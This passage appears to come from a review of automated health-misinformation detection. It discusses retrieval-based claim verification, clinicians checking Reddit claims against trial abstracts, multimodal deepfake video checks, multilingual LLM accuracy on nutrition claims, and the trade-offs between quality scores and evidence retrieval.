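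The retrieved papers did not always address the claim. For a claim about homemade oxygen devices, the corrective version retrieved a paper about pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen but do not supply oxygen, and correctly reported that it could not reach a verdict. But in another published example, it responded to a claim about pangolins by discussing a new wave of infections, and labeled the claim true.

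### Claims that people make in practice

The claims in these tests were short and clear, such as "Chewing raw onions can prevent COVID-19." People often speak less clearly. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts checked claims from Reddit posts, using ten automatically retrieved abstracts of randomised trials for each claim. In the final round of five claims, the experts found no relevant abstract in 20 of their 25 judgements. Agreement on the verdicts was very low (kappa 0.12).

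One post said that pineapple juice was "good for sinus issues", but not whether it helped immediately or over time. Another asked about grapefruit and two epilepsy drugs, a combination that no trial had studied. Some trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned people to smoke. A system that treated missing trials as evidence against a claim would therefore reject some true claims. Searching other kinds of studies would help with the smoking example, but not with the vague wording about pineapple juice.

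Barone, Romano and colleagues (2025) applied retrieval to video in *Combating Biomedical Misinformation through Multi-modal Claim Detection and Evidence-based Verification*. Their system transcribes the speech, uses an LLM to pick out claims, searches abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and labels each claim true, false or lacking enough information. On three sets of written claims, its best F1 scores were 0.70, 0.95 and 0.61. Labeling every claim in the second set true would score 0.90, so the 0.95 is a modest improvement.

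The system also correctly sorted 40 videos, 20 deepfakes and 20 authentic videos with verified health information. It called a video fake if it contained at least one false claim. The result is promising, but Barone and colleagues call it preliminary. The test did not include harder cases, such as deepfakes that give sound advice or real doctors who give bad advice.

### Checking claims in other languages

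Most of these tests used English. In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested seven LLMs, without retrieval, on 1,975 written nutrition and health claims in 21 languages. UK or EU regulators had authorised all the claims, so a model that accepted everything would have been 100% accurate.

The test therefore measures only how often models wrongly reject supported claims. On average, they rejected about 3% in English, 8% in Korean and 11% in Persian. A detector built on these models would probably wrongly flag accurate videos more often in Persian than in English, but the test does not show whether it would also miss more misinformation.

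In a second test, the models judged 9,088 written public health claims labelled true or false, and got about 28% to 44% of them wrong, depending on the model. If the claims had the same mix of true and false as the full collection they came from, the weakest model did worse than always answering "true", which would have been wrong about 37% of the time. Errors were most common on general health topics and scientific abstracts. In an informal check, Garg and Fetzer found that the models struggled with long, hedged sentences. The two researchers left out the most advanced models of the time because of the cost, so newer models may do considerably better.

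### What each method can catch

Quality scoring and retrieval fail on different videos. The table shows the likely results if both methods work as intended.

| Video | Quality score | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Polished video with a false cure and a reference | High, so it passes | Can find studies that contradict the claim |
| Short, accurate clip with no sources | Low | Can find studies that support the claim |
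| Anecdote with no stated conclusion | Low, for relying on one case | Finds nothing useful unless the system infers "garlic cured me" |
| Accurate hospital figures that make a vaccine look useless | Unreliable, because DISCERN is about treatments | Confirms the figures unless the system checks the implied claim |

In the last two rows, retrieval helps only if the system searches for the conclusion viewers are likely to draw, such as "the vaccine does not prevent hospital admission".

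A low quality score is better suited to a note than to a misinformation label. A note such as "This video names no sources and mentions no risks" would be accurate for both the paracetamol clip and a bogus cure. The polished garlic video would need a note based on retrieved evidence, with a link to the studies so viewers could check it.
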